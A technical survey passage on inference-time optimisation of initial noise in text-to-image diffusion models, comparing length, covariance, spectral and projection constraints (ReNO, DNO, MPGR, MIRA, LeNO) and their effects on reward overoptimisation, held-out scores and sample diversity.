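Typical noise in $D$ dimensions has a length close to $\sqrt D$ because its squared length is the sum of $D$ independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. FLUX, an open text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs, starts from 65,536 random numbers, so its noise vectors have a typical length of 256. The standard deviation is 0.7, and about one draw in 45,000 has a length outside 253 to 259. Nearly all the noise therefore lies in a thin spherical shell around the origin.

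The zero vector is far inside this shell, although the Gaussian density is highest there. For FLUX, the density at zero is about $10^{14{,}231}$ times the density at a typical draw. A sampler still never draws anything near zero, because there is almost no volume there. The volume available at length $r$ grows as $r^{D-1}$, so the density of the length is proportional to

$$r^{D-1}e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{D-1}$.

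Developers train the network on Gaussian noise, which almost never falls outside the shell, so nothing in training controls its predictions there. Tang and colleagues identify the resulting errors as a critical cause of out-of-distribution samples. They constructed two unusual noise vectors by hand and gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the "black duck" prompt. One, the zero vector, produced a picture with nothing recognisable in it. If they used their standard stochastic sampler, the zeros would also have removed the fresh noise that each step should add, leaving the network with a smoother latent than it was trained on for that stage.

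For the other vector, they drew a quarter of the required numbers from a Gaussian and repeated them four times. This also produced a poor picture, although the vector's length was about right. So a vector can be on the shell and still be unlike the noise used in training, which has no repeating pattern.

Gradient ascent can cause both problems. Taking many steps in a consistent direction changes the length of the noise vector, and a gradient with a regular structure adds that structure to the noise.

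### Penalising the length

The simplest remedy is to penalise noise whose length is unusual. ReNO, a method for optimising the noise of one-step generators, uses the negative logarithm of the length's density:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{norm}}(z) = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} - (D-1)\log\|z\| + \text{constant}.$$

The penalty is smallest at $\|z\|^2=D-1$, so it pulls the noise towards the shell. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) reports that DOODL, an earlier gradient method, instead rescales the optimised noise to its original length.

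Length is a weak test of whether a vector looks like noise, as the eight-unit shift discussed earlier showed. Adding 0.1 to each of the 16,384 entries for Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises the typical length only to 128.64, which is well within the normal range, but it moves the mean of the entries nearly 13 standard deviations from its expected value. Sorting the entries of a real draw from smallest to largest turns the noise into a smooth ramp without changing the length.

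Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) tested this weakness on FLUX in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They started from a latent with a checkerboard pattern and minimised each penalty to see whether it would restore ordinary noise. After 10,000 iterations, a strong checkerboard remained with the length penalty and with two other penalties that depend only on the distribution of individual entries.

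### Testing means and covariances

The DNO penalty checks more properties of the noise. It divides the noise into $m$ short subvectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each with $k$ entries, and computes

$$\delta_1 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\Big\|, \qquad \delta_2 = \Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_iz_i^\top - I_k\Big\|.$$

For Gaussian noise, both should be close to zero. The first detects a shift in the mean. The second detects entries that are too large or too small, and entries that vary together. Standard concentration inequalities then bound the probability that a random draw would deviate as much as the optimised noise does. For the mean, the bound is

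$$p_1(\delta_1) = 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m\delta_1^2}{2k}\Big),$$

capped at 1, and a similar formula gives $p_2$ for the covariance. In the example above, where every entry is 0.1 too high, $k=2$ gives $\delta_1\approx0.14$ and a probability of at most about $3\times10^{-18}$. The length test would have accepted the same vector.

Gaussian noise has no preferred order, so Tang and colleagues repeat the test on random permutations $\Pi$ of the entries. The full objective is

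$$\max_z\; r(M_\theta(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_\Pi\big[\log p_1(\delta_1(\Pi z)) + \log p_2(\delta_2(\Pi z))\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the cap, deviations within the normal range cost nothing.

To test the penalty, they paired prompts for black animals with a brightness reward and prompts for white animals with a darkness reward, so each prompt conflicted with its reward. Across 1,000 random seeds, the reward rose slightly more slowly with the penalty, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout, according to CLIP score and a second image-text matching model. In pairs of example pictures with nearly the same reward, the animal was more likely to be the wrong colour in the one made without the penalty. The penalised runs could satisfy the reward with a purely bright or dark background, without changing the animal.

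Rewards trained on human preferences caused fewer problems. When Tang and colleagues optimised Aesthetic Score, the noise became improbable much more slowly than when they optimised brightness. They attribute this to the low scores that Aesthetic Score gives many out-of-distribution images. HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not being optimised, still fell without the penalty. Adding the penalty prevented the fall, and Aesthetic Score rose about as fast.

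They recommend tuning the penalty strength $\gamma$ for each reward and prompt, and used 1 for brightness and 0.1 for the human-preference rewards. A higher value gives more protection but slows the rise in reward.

### Testing the spectrum

Hwang and colleagues look for patterns in the frequencies of the noise. Their method, known as MPGR, applies a discrete Fourier transform, which expresses the vector as a sum of waves. A pattern concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads it evenly on average. If $\hat z_k$ is the coefficient of frequency $k$, then for real noise the mean of $|\hat z_k|/\sqrt D$ is $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.886$ at almost every frequency. The penalty averages this quantity over groups $S$ of 16 frequencies and adds up the deviations:

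$$\mathcal L_{\text{power}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal S}\bigg|\frac1{16}\sum_{k\in S}\frac{|\hat z_k|}{\sqrt D} - 0.875\bigg|,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of groups. The grouping is deliberate. A penalty on each frequency separately would push every magnitude towards its single most likely value, but the magnitudes of real noise vary a lot. MPGR also penalises errors in the mean and average square of the entries.

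In the checkerboard test, MPGR made the latent resemble ordinary noise, and FLUX produced a clean picture of a guitar from it. The DNO penalty did better than the length penalty but left visible structure in the latent and unnatural textures in the picture. The DNO penalty also took about 50 times as long as MPGR.

MPGR shuffles the vector's entries before computing the spectrum, and DNO does the same before computing covariances. This shuffling weakens the theoretical case for both methods. Averaged over all possible shuffles, a penalty depends only on the vector's values, not their order, so a sorted vector has the same average penalty as a random arrangement of the same entries. The methods may have broken up the checkerboard because each new shuffle pushes the entries in slightly different directions, which adds randomness.

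MPGR also helped when Hwang and colleagues ran FLUX for 500 iterations with Aesthetic Score as the reward to optimise. Without a penalty, the held-out HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. MPGR gave a higher target reward and higher held-out scores than ReNO's or DNO's penalty at every checkpoint. Hwang and colleagues caution that a low MPGR penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is Gaussian.

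### Rotating the noise

A penalty can always be outweighed by a large enough reward, so some methods impose a hard constraint instead. Jajal and colleagues use evolutionary algorithms, which generate a population of candidates, score the resulting pictures, and use the best candidates to produce the next population. In one version, the algorithm searches for a matrix $A$ to apply to the initial noise. A standard procedure called QR decomposition extracts from $A$ an orthonormal matrix $Q$, which only rotates or reflects vectors, and the generator receives

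$$z' = Qz, \qquad \|z'\| = \|z\|.$$

The new noise has exactly the same length as the old, however long the search runs. Searching over the noise directly is more fragile. In early experiments, Jajal and colleagues started some searches from a Gaussian centred at zero, and these could leave the shell within a few updates and produce poor images. They got better results by centring the search on a random draw and giving it a small initial spread.

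If someone chose $Q$ before drawing $z$, then $z'$ would be exactly Gaussian. But the search chooses $Q$ for the reward it gives with a particular $z$. A rotation can take $z$ to any other vector of the same length, so the constraint fixes the length of $z'$ but allows any pattern, including a checkerboard.

In one of their experiments, keeping the length of the noise fixed did little to prevent bad samples. The reward favoured small JPEG files, the model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the prompts were the 200 in DrawBench, a benchmark of difficult image descriptions. The PGPE algorithm searched over rotations of the noise for 15 steps, with 16 candidates per step. The smallest file for each prompt averaged 18.3 kB, compared with 66.9 kB for random search. Many of the pictures left out important parts of the prompt, and some were nearly a single colour. File size, like brightness, is unusually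 easy to improve by ignoring the prompt, so this is a severe test.

### Projecting onto white noise

Hwang and Sung combine a hard constraint with the spectral test. They remove the redundant half of the Fourier transform, which leaves 32,768 complex coefficients $y_k$ for FLUX, and divide them into blocks of $B=16$ neighbouring frequencies. Each block must satisfy

$$\sum_{k\in\text{block}}|y_k| = \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}B, \qquad \sum_{k\in\text{block}}|y_k|^2 = B.$$

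These are the average values for white Gaussian noise, whose entries are uncorrelated. Together the blocks impose 4,096 equations, which fix the total length at 256 and prevent any frequency from dominating. The equations don't restrict the phases of the waves, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall.

Real noise satisfies these equations only approximately, but it is close to a vector that satisfies them exactly. In a million random draws, the angle between the draw and the nearest such vector was never more than about 9 degrees.

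To find the nearest vector, the program subtracts a common amount from the magnitudes in each block, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest, without changing the phases. At each optimisation step, it projects the reward gradient in this way, updates the noise, and then projects the noise. The first projection spreads each update across all frequencies, and the second keeps the noise on the constraint set. Both have closed-form solutions and account for about 0.04% of the running time.

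The main experiment used a version of FLUX that generates a picture in one step. Hwang and Sung optimised Aesthetic Score on simple animal prompts for 200 iterations, which took about four minutes per picture. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were the held-out rewards.

| Method | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
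| Optimisation without a constraint | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| DNO penalty | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
| MPGR penalty | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| Projection | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

ReNO's length penalty reached 7.06, with a PickScore of 0.219. Projection raised the target reward by almost three points, while the penalties raised it by about one. Projection also left all three held-out averages slightly above the base model's. The paper reports an Inception Score close to the base model's.

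The higher target reward must come from faster or better optimisation, because an unconstrained optimiser could in principle reach every noise vector available to the projection method and so at least match its reward. It had not found such vectors after 200 iterations. Projecting the gradient accounts for most of the improvement, since this step alone gave an Aesthetic Score of 8.65. However, ImageReward was then only 0.768, and it rose above the base model's value only when the noise was projected as well.

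Hwang and Sung also tested the constraint with all 32,768 coefficients in one block, which fixed the overall length but left individual frequencies almost free. Aesthetic Score still reached 7.88, but PickScore fell to 0.211 and HPSv2 to 0.262, slightly lower than with no constraint. This result shows why the small blocks matter, and it is the clearest evidence that keeping the noise on the shell does not by itself prevent bad samples.

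The penalties can protect quality better than the table shows, because their effect depends on their weight. When Hwang and Sung raised the weight of the DNO penalty from 2 to 4, PickScore rose to 0.220 and HPSv2 to 0.298, both at least as high as for the base model. Aesthetic Score stayed at 6.99. A well-tuned penalty thus seems able to preserve the held-out scores on this task, but projection preserves them at a much higher reward and has no weight to tune.

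Results on other models and rewards were similar but less uniform. On SANA-Sprint, another fast image generator, projection raised Aesthetic Score from 6.79 to 8.16 with almost no change in PickScore or HPSv2, while ImageReward fell from 1.056 to 1.040. In a larger test on FLUX that used 1,000 prompts and targeted PickScore, HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62.

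The held-out scores come from learned models, and ImageReward is the only one that does not rely on CLIP, as the target does, so its rise is the most reassuring of the three results. PickScore varies little here, and even unconstrained optimisation lowered it by only 0.006, so its nearly constant average is weaker evidence of preserved quality than it appears.

The distribution can also move far from the base model's even when held-out scores are good. The best of 60 ordinary FLUX samples averaged 6.53 on Aesthetic Score, and the best of 200 averaged 6.65. Both averages suggest a standard deviation of about 0.24 for a given prompt. Under the same Gaussian assumption as before, a gain of 2.9 points is about 12 standard deviations and requires a KL divergence of at least 70 nats. This estimate is even rougher than the one for DNO, but a shift a tenth as large would still be substantial.

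## Is it enough that the optimised noise still looks Gaussian?

The constraints described so far all act on the noise. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that a method must instead limit how far the distribution of pictures moves, because a small change to the noise can change the picture a great deal. In one of their examples, DNO was given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and, with its noise penalty switched on, produced an image with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly.

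They are right that Gaussian-looking noise is not enough, but the reason they give is not the main one.

### Two kinds of closeness

Their Proposition 1 states that closeness in the noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. The proof replaces the sampler with a one-dimensional process, $x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$, which starts at $x_T=z$ and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each of $T$ steps. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ then lead to two Gaussian distributions of outputs, and the divergence between them is

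$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2, \qquad |\theta|>1.$$

The factor in front grows without limit as $\theta$, which stands for the network's weights, grows. But any one model's weights are frozen, so the factor is constant and bringing the two starting values closer shrinks the divergence. With $\theta=1.1$ and $\sigma=1$, starting values 0.1 apart give a divergence of about 0.006 nats after one step and 0.001 after 50. The proposition is best read as a warning that the constant may be very large for a real network. Zhai and colleagues support this with pairs of pictures that look clearly different although their initial noise is almost the same.

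Zhai and colleagues describe DNO as limiting the size of the noise updates, but its penalty measures whether the new noise looks like a Gaussian draw, not how far it is from the starting noise. DNO therefore does not rely on the kind of closeness that the proposition rules out. Two independent draws in 16,384 dimensions are typically about 181 apart, which is more than the length of either, and both still look Gaussian. They also usually produce different pictures, which gives the base model its variety. A large change in the picture is therefore not in itself a sign of a problem, since the new picture may be just as ordinary as the old one.

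The proposition does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because it concerns the distance between two individual vectors, while the inequality concerns two distributions of noise. The inequality holds however sensitive the network is.

### MIRA's penalty

MIRA, the method that the paper proposes, starts from the objective

$$\max_z\; r(x_0,c) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|z,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_0|z_0,c)\big),$$

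where $z_0$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished picture and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence directly for images, so Zhai and colleagues derive a substitute. The divergence between two distributions of finished pictures is at most the divergence between the distributions of whole sampling paths. Each step of a stochastic sampler is Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_t$ that the network predicts and a variance $\sigma_t^2$, so its log-density is $-\|x_t-\mu_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. The gradient of that log-density, called the score, is $s=-(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Writing the log-density in terms of the score and subtracting gives, up to a factor of one half,

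$$\mathbb E\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\|s(x_t|z_0,c)\|^2-\|s(x_t|z,c)\|^2\big).$$

The algorithm runs the sampler once with $z_0$ and records the sum $S_0=\sum_t\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$. At each optimisation step, it runs the sampler with the current $z$, computes the reward $r$ and the new sum $S$, and takes a gradient step to reduce the loss $-r+\beta(S_0-S)$.

This penalty is not a KL divergence. Swapping $z$ and $z_0$ reverses the sign of $S_0-S$, whereas a divergence is never negative in either direction. The mismatch arises because the derivation evaluates both scores on the same path, while the algorithm takes $S_0$ from one path and $S$ from another. Zhai and colleagues observe small negative values and attribute them to the finite number of samples, but more samples would not remove the problem. Because $S_0$ is a constant, it does not affect the gradient, so the program maximises $r+\beta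 S$ and keeps rewarding a larger $S$ after it exceeds $S_0$.

It is also unclear which distributions the penalty compares. In the experiments, MIRA optimises the initial noise and the noise at every later step, as DNO does. Once these are fixed, the sampler can produce only one image, so the divergence between two such outcomes is zero if the images are identical and infinite otherwise. If MIRA optimised only the initial noise, the comparison would make sense, but it would need no approximation. $z$ would directly affect only the first step, so all later terms would cancel and the exact divergence between paths would be $\|\mu(z)-\mu(z_0)\|^2/2\sigma^2$.

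Under the derivation's definition of the score, $x_t-\mu_t$ is the fresh noise multiplied by $\sigma_t$, so $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ is the squared length of that noise. The supposed image-space penalty would then be a penalty on the noise's length that discourages short vectors but not long ones. If the network's general estimate of the score is used instead, the sum reflects how much noise the network detects in the unfinished picture. Keeping that quantity high may well discourage flat, washed-out images, so MIRA could work even without the justification given for it.

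### What MIRA's tests found

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 animal prompts, with 50 optimisation steps and 100 sampling steps per image. Zhai and colleagues measured drift as the CMMD from 900 reference images generated by the base model, which was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's. They don't report the CMMD for a second set of base-model images, so part of the 0.063 could be sampling error. They also plot $S_0-S$, which grows for DNO and stays near zero for MIRA, but this is weak evidence because MIRA optimises that quantity.

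However, the two methods reached very different rewards. The table shows the average rewards on the animal prompts and how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, preferred each method's picture to the base model's.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Preferred to base | Brightness | Preferred to base | Darkness | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | – | −0.12 | – | 0.09 | – |
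| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 55.6% | 0.11 | 75.6% | 0.35 | 61.1% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42.2% | 0.95 | 75.6% | 1.04 | 66.7% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60.0% | 0.81 | 91.1% | 0.89 | 88.9% |

On Aesthetic Score, MIRA achieved less than a tenth of DNO's gain. It also scored lower than best-of-50, which took under two minutes per image, compared with five for MIRA. The best-of-30, best-of-40 and best-of-50 averages all imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 for the base model's scores. With that value, the earlier Gaussian estimate gives a minimum divergence of 0.36 nats for MIRA's gain and 62 nats for DNO's. A method that barely raises the reward should stay near the base model, whatever penalty it uses.

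A fairer test would stop DNO when it reached a reward of 5.65. In the original DNO experiments, it reached 5.75 within one minute of optimisation. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early gives better prompt matching at a lower reward, and raising $\beta$ in MIRA has the same effect.

The brightness and darkness rewards provide better evidence for MIRA, because it kept about 85% of DNO's gain on them. GPT-4o still chose MIRA's images over DNO's on 78% of the animal prompts for brightness and 64% for darkness. The difference in reward seems too small to fully explain how often it chose MIRA's. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost entirely black images that left out the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat recognisable.

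Zhai and colleagues also treat a reward that rises with the number of sampling steps as a sign of reward hacking. DNO's Aesthetic Score rose as they added steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. But with a stochastic sampler, each added step brings another noise vector to optimise, so the reward could rise simply because the optimiser has more variables to adjust.

MIRA has a variant, MIRA-DPO, for rewards without a usable gradient. It optimises two noise vectors together, checks which picture scores higher, and adjusts both vectors to raise the winner's $S_0-S$ relative to the loser's. In two examples that rewarded small JPEG files, DNO's pictures became nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's still showed a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. MIRA's penalty is meant to keep $S_0-S$ down, but the variant's loss raises it for the winner, so the variant's success in these examples is weak evidence that the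 penalty works.

### How much a typicality test can miss

A stronger objection to typicality tests is that they examine one noise vector at a time, whereas KL divergence compares whole distributions. If a program drew one ordinary Gaussian vector and reused it for every image, the vector would pass any typicality test. But the model would produce the same picture every time, and the KL divergence from the base distribution would normally be infinite.

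Less extreme changes can be just as hard to see. Suppose a program adds one fixed vector of length 5 to every noise draw for FLUX. A typical draw has a length of 256, so the shift is about 2% of that. It raises the typical length to 256.05, while ordinary draws vary by about 0.7. The KL divergence between a Gaussian and a shifted copy is half the squared length of the shift, here

$$\frac{5^2}{2}=12.5\ \text{nats},$$

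which is as much as picking the best of about 730,000 samples.

The more detailed tests also fail to detect the shift if it has no obvious pattern. If half of the shift's entries are positive and half negative, in random order, the mean of the noise does not change. The average squared entry rises by 0.0004, compared with a natural variation of 0.0055. In the frequency test, the expected energy of a block of 16 coefficients rises from 16 to 16.006, while real blocks vary by about 4. Projection onto white noise would leave nearly all of the shift in place, because no frequency stands out.

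Someone who knew the direction of the shift could detect it easily. Along that direction, ordinary noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shifted noise has mean 5. The frozen network may be sensitive to that direction. If it produced a broken picture whenever the noise went beyond 4.26 along it, it would break on one in 100,000 ordinary samples and 77% of the shifted ones. This is the worst case for a shift of that size, but an optimiser does search for directions that change the output.

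Length tests in particular get weaker as models get larger. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video models used to test robots, proves that the width of the shell containing most Gaussian noise barely changes as the dimension grows. But in higher dimensions, a shift of a given size changes the typical length of the noise less. For FLUX, a shift has to reach a KL divergence of about 181 nats before the typical length moves by one standard deviation.

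Averaging many noise vectors would make the shift easier to detect. The mean of 100 ordinary FLUX vectors has a length of about 25.6, while the mean of 100 shifted vectors has a length of about 26.1, nearly seven standard deviations more. This check would find a shift shared by all optimised images for a prompt, even if its direction were unknown. It could miss corrections that differ between starting vectors, as they usually do in direct noise optimisation. LeNO, the learned method described earlier, instead bounds the divergence of the whole noise distribution, which is the right quantity to bound, although the bound may be loose.

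Improbable noise is still a good reason to distrust a picture, although passing a typicality test is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. When Tang and colleagues optimised brightness, the noise became less probable by their measure, and two scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell at the same time.

Stricter constraints have also worked better than Zhai and colleagues' argument would suggest. Hwang and Sung's projection method checks only the noise, yet on FLUX it raised Aesthetic Score by almost three points while the held-out scores stayed level. The distribution of images still shifted. With 1,125 images per set, the FID was 14.5 between two sets of unoptimised images, but 26.8 and 26.3 between the optimised images and those two sets. Hwang and Sung regard the difference as genuine improvement, and it may be, but the higher FID shows only that the optimised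 images are different.

*NoiseTilt* (2026) also addresses the problem through the noise. It criticises soft penalties for guaranteeing nothing and exact constraints for distorting noise that was already fine. Its method turns the reward gradient into something that resembles Gaussian noise before adding it to the sampling process, and corrects a statistic only when it lies outside the range expected by chance. This avoids needless distortion, but a shift like the one above would still go uncorrected because all its visible statistics lie within that range.

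A perfect constraint on the pictures would not fix a flawed reward either, such as the one that overrated sunsets. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns fine-tuning, points out that when the base model is equally likely to produce two pictures, the reward-tilted distribution favours the one with the higher reward, even if it is the worse picture.

### Who judges the pictures?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies reward hacking by whether people judge the images to be worse. Under this criterion, every automatic score is a substitute for human judgement.

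Held-out rewards are the easiest substitute, but the result depends on when researchers measure them. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked PickScore as a held-out measure while training image models on another reward. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell, so a good result early in a run is weak evidence of what happens under stronger optimisation. The trained models also began to add people that the prompt had not mentioned and drifted towards an anime style. A held-out reward model with the same biases as the training reward could miss both changes.

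Fine detail is another weak point. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), which proposes a rival method, followed DNO for 30 steps with PickScore as the reward and found that unnatural noise patterns appeared in textured areas. It argues that this happens because reward models are oversensitive to fine detail, so the gradient adds texture more readily than it improves the composition. Held-out rewards that build on the same image encoder as the target reward may share this weakness.

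Some researchers therefore add tests of prompt matching. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimises HPSv2 and also measures CLIP score and VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to assess whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. ReNeg, an earlier method in its comparison, scored below the base model on both. In the MIRA experiments with Aesthetic Score as the target, DNO's CLIP score was 22.96 and MIRA's was 25.96. These tests would detect a missing fly, but ugly lighting could easily go undetected.

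Vision-language judges can compare whole pictures, but their instructions influence the outcome. Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose the picture that maximised the reward without departing from the prompt and, with lower priority, to avoid vivid colours, extreme sharpening and stylised shapes, and to prefer soft, natural lighting. DNO tends to produce several of these faults, so the instructions favour MIRA to some extent. The samples were also small. For Aesthetic Score, DNO beat the base model on 19 of 45 prompts (42.2%) and MIRA did so on 27 (60.0%), and neither result differs clearly from an even split.

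Human raters, who had no such list of faults, also preferred MIRA to DNO. The study asked 100 anonymous volunteers which of two pictures they would rather receive for a prompt, weighing faithfulness and looks as they saw fit. An answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a vote for each method. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Aesthetic Score as the reward, MIRA won 80.30% of the comparisons with DNO, close to the 80.0% in which GPT-4o had preferred it. MIRA's pictures scored 5.65 and DNO's scored 9.04, so the votes are direct evidence that the highest Aesthetic Scores had stopped measuring what people want. Tang and colleagues had found that DNO's penalty protected the held-out scores when they optimised the same reward. The two studies used different sampling settings, so their findings may not conflict, but level held-out scores clearly cannot replace human ratings.

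The preference was much weaker on SDXL, a larger image model. With a more varied set of 50 prompts and HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA won 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. On SDXL-Turbo, a faster version, it won 63.35% against ReNO, which uses the length penalty. The model, prompts and reward all changed, so the results do not show why the margin shrank. One plausible reason is that HPSv2 takes the prompt into account and is harder to exploit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO had raised the HPSv2 score only from 0.278 to 0.287. With so few prompts, a result this close to 50% could also depend on which ones the study included.

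None of these studies had people compare pictures with equal rewards, which would separate the effect of a better constraint from that of weaker optimisation. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which cites MIRA, shows pictures from its method beside those of TDPO, an earlier alignment method, at similar reward scores. Its pictures remain varied and match their prompts, while TDPO's lose variety and content. Hwang and Sung report no human ratings, so their work doesn't show whether people would prefer their FLUX pictures, scoring 8.91, to the originals, scoring 5.99.

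## How much diversity is lost as the reward rises?

A set of pictures can lose variety even when every picture in it looks good. Held-out rewards cannot detect this loss because they score one picture at a time. A one-dimensional model shows how the loss can happen.

### A reward with one peak

Suppose the frozen generator simply returns its input, so the base distribution is a standard Gaussian, and let the reward be $r(x)=-(x-2)^2$. This is the earlier example with a reward twice as steep. The gradient is $-2(x-2)$, so each ascent step of size 0.1 removes a fifth of a sample's distance from the peak. After $t$ steps the samples have

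$$\text{mean } m = 2\,(1-0.8^t), \qquad \text{standard deviation } s = 0.8^t.$$

Ten steps give a mean of 1.79 and a standard deviation of 0.107. The KL divergence of such a Gaussian from the base distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \underbrace{\tfrac12 m^2}_{\text{moving}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,(s^2-1-\ln s^2)}_{\text{narrowing}}.$$

After ten ascent steps, the KL divergence from the base distribution is 3.33 nats, of which 1.59 come from the shift in the mean and 1.74 from the narrower spread. The reward-tilted distribution with the same mean reward has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which is twice the spread left after ten steps. Its divergence is 2.85 nats, with 1.81 from the shift and 1.04 from the narrowing. Further ascent steps shrink the spread towards zero, even though the weights don't change.

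In this model, the mean reward depends only on the remaining spread $s$. It is $-5s^2$ for ascent and $-(s^2+4s^4)$ for the tilted distribution, so both rise from $-5$ at $s=1$ toward a maximum of 0 as $s$ shrinks.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Spread left after ascent | Spread left after tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
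| 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Ascent loses half the spread in reaching three-quarters of the reward gain. It loses four-fifths of the remaining spread in reaching 99% of the gain, which leaves a tenth of the original. A diversity figure therefore means little unless the size of the reward gain is reported with it.

### Many peaks, and stopping early

Real reward landscapes probably have many local maxima, which can hide or soften the loss of diversity. For example, $r(x)=\cos(2\pi x)$ has a peak at every whole number. With small steps, each sample climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. All variation around each peak disappears and the KL divergence tends to infinity, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.04. The samples end up as varied as if they were spread evenly over about 4.3 peaks. An image optimiser could likewise keep the large differences between starting points, such as pose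 and composition, while removing finer variation.

Gradient ascent preserves this diversity because it gets stuck on local reward peaks. If the peaks had different heights, it would leave many samples on the lower ones, whereas a strong tilt would put nearly all the probability on the highest peak. An optimiser that finds higher peaks could therefore lose more diversity.

In a toy experiment by Kim and colleagues, a frozen flow model produces four clusters of points, and each of two conditions rewards a different pair. LeNO, their learned noise correction, sent most samples to the rewarded pair. If the four clusters were equally common at first, keeping only two would lower the entropy across clusters by $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats and halve the number of kinds of sample, even if each remaining cluster kept its full internal variety.

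Stopping early also limits the loss of diversity, as the first rows of the table show. *ReNO* (2024), which uses the length penalty described earlier, takes only 50 steps per image and clips the gradient so that no single update is large. The finished images still share significant details with the ones they started from, which *ReNO* attributes partly to the clipping. Clipping does not guarantee this, however, because with ReNO's momentum setting, 50 clipped updates in the same direction could move the noise about 200 units. The typical distance between two independent draws in 16,384 dimensions is only 181. In practice, the updates presumably do not all point the same way.

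### Variety within a prompt

The ReNO paper measured within-prompt diversity with 50 starting noises for each of 110 prompts. It used SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, one-step models that produce less varied images than the slower models they derive from. Optimisation made the images more varied. The average DINO distance between two images for the same prompt rose from 0.230 to 0.288 on SD-Turbo and from 0.165 to 0.237 on SDXL-Turbo, closing roughly 40% and 50% of the gap to the slower models. LPIPS also increased.

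Weak optimisation doesn't seem to explain this result. ImageReward rose from 0.55 to 1.24 on SD-Turbo even when *ReNO* optimised only the other three rewards. Visual artefacts could have inflated the distances, but they probably don't explain most of the increase, because human raters preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's own in up to 77% of comparisons.

The suggested explanation is that optimisation adds structure to the noise and moves it away from the Gaussian's zero mean, so the optimised noise vectors differ more from each other than ordinary draws do. If this is right, the extra variety comes from leaving the base distribution. Users may welcome it, but it isn't evidence that optimisation preserved what the model learned in pretraining.

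### Small gains: the LeNO experiments

LeNO applies one learned correction to all starting noises, whereas ReNO searches separately from each one. LeNO lost almost no diversity on images. Kim and colleagues trained a separate correction for each of three rewards on SDXL-Turbo. They generated images for 100 held-out prompts, with and without the correction, using the same eight starting noises per prompt. The diversity figures below are for training step 800, and the gains come from the same prompts and starting noises.

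| Reward optimised | Gain in that reward | Gain in base standard deviations | LPIPS diversity kept | DINO diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.06 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| PickScore | 0.47 | 1.4 | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.23 | 1.6 | 104.9% | 105.5% |

The third column is an estimate based on the standard deviation of the base scores, inferred from the paper's best-of-800 results with the Gaussian method applied earlier to DNO. Those results come from different prompts. ImageReward scores also rarely exceed 2, which would make their spread look too small and the gain too large. Even so, the estimates suggest that all three gains need very little change in the model's output distribution. The largest would require a KL divergence of at least about 1.3 nats.

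Image quality did not seem to suffer. Average scores from MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, two networks that rate image quality without a reference picture, rose after each kind of training. No correction lowered the average of a reward it did not target. In a separate test on SANA-Sprint with four rewards combined, LeNO raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.70. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check images against their prompts.

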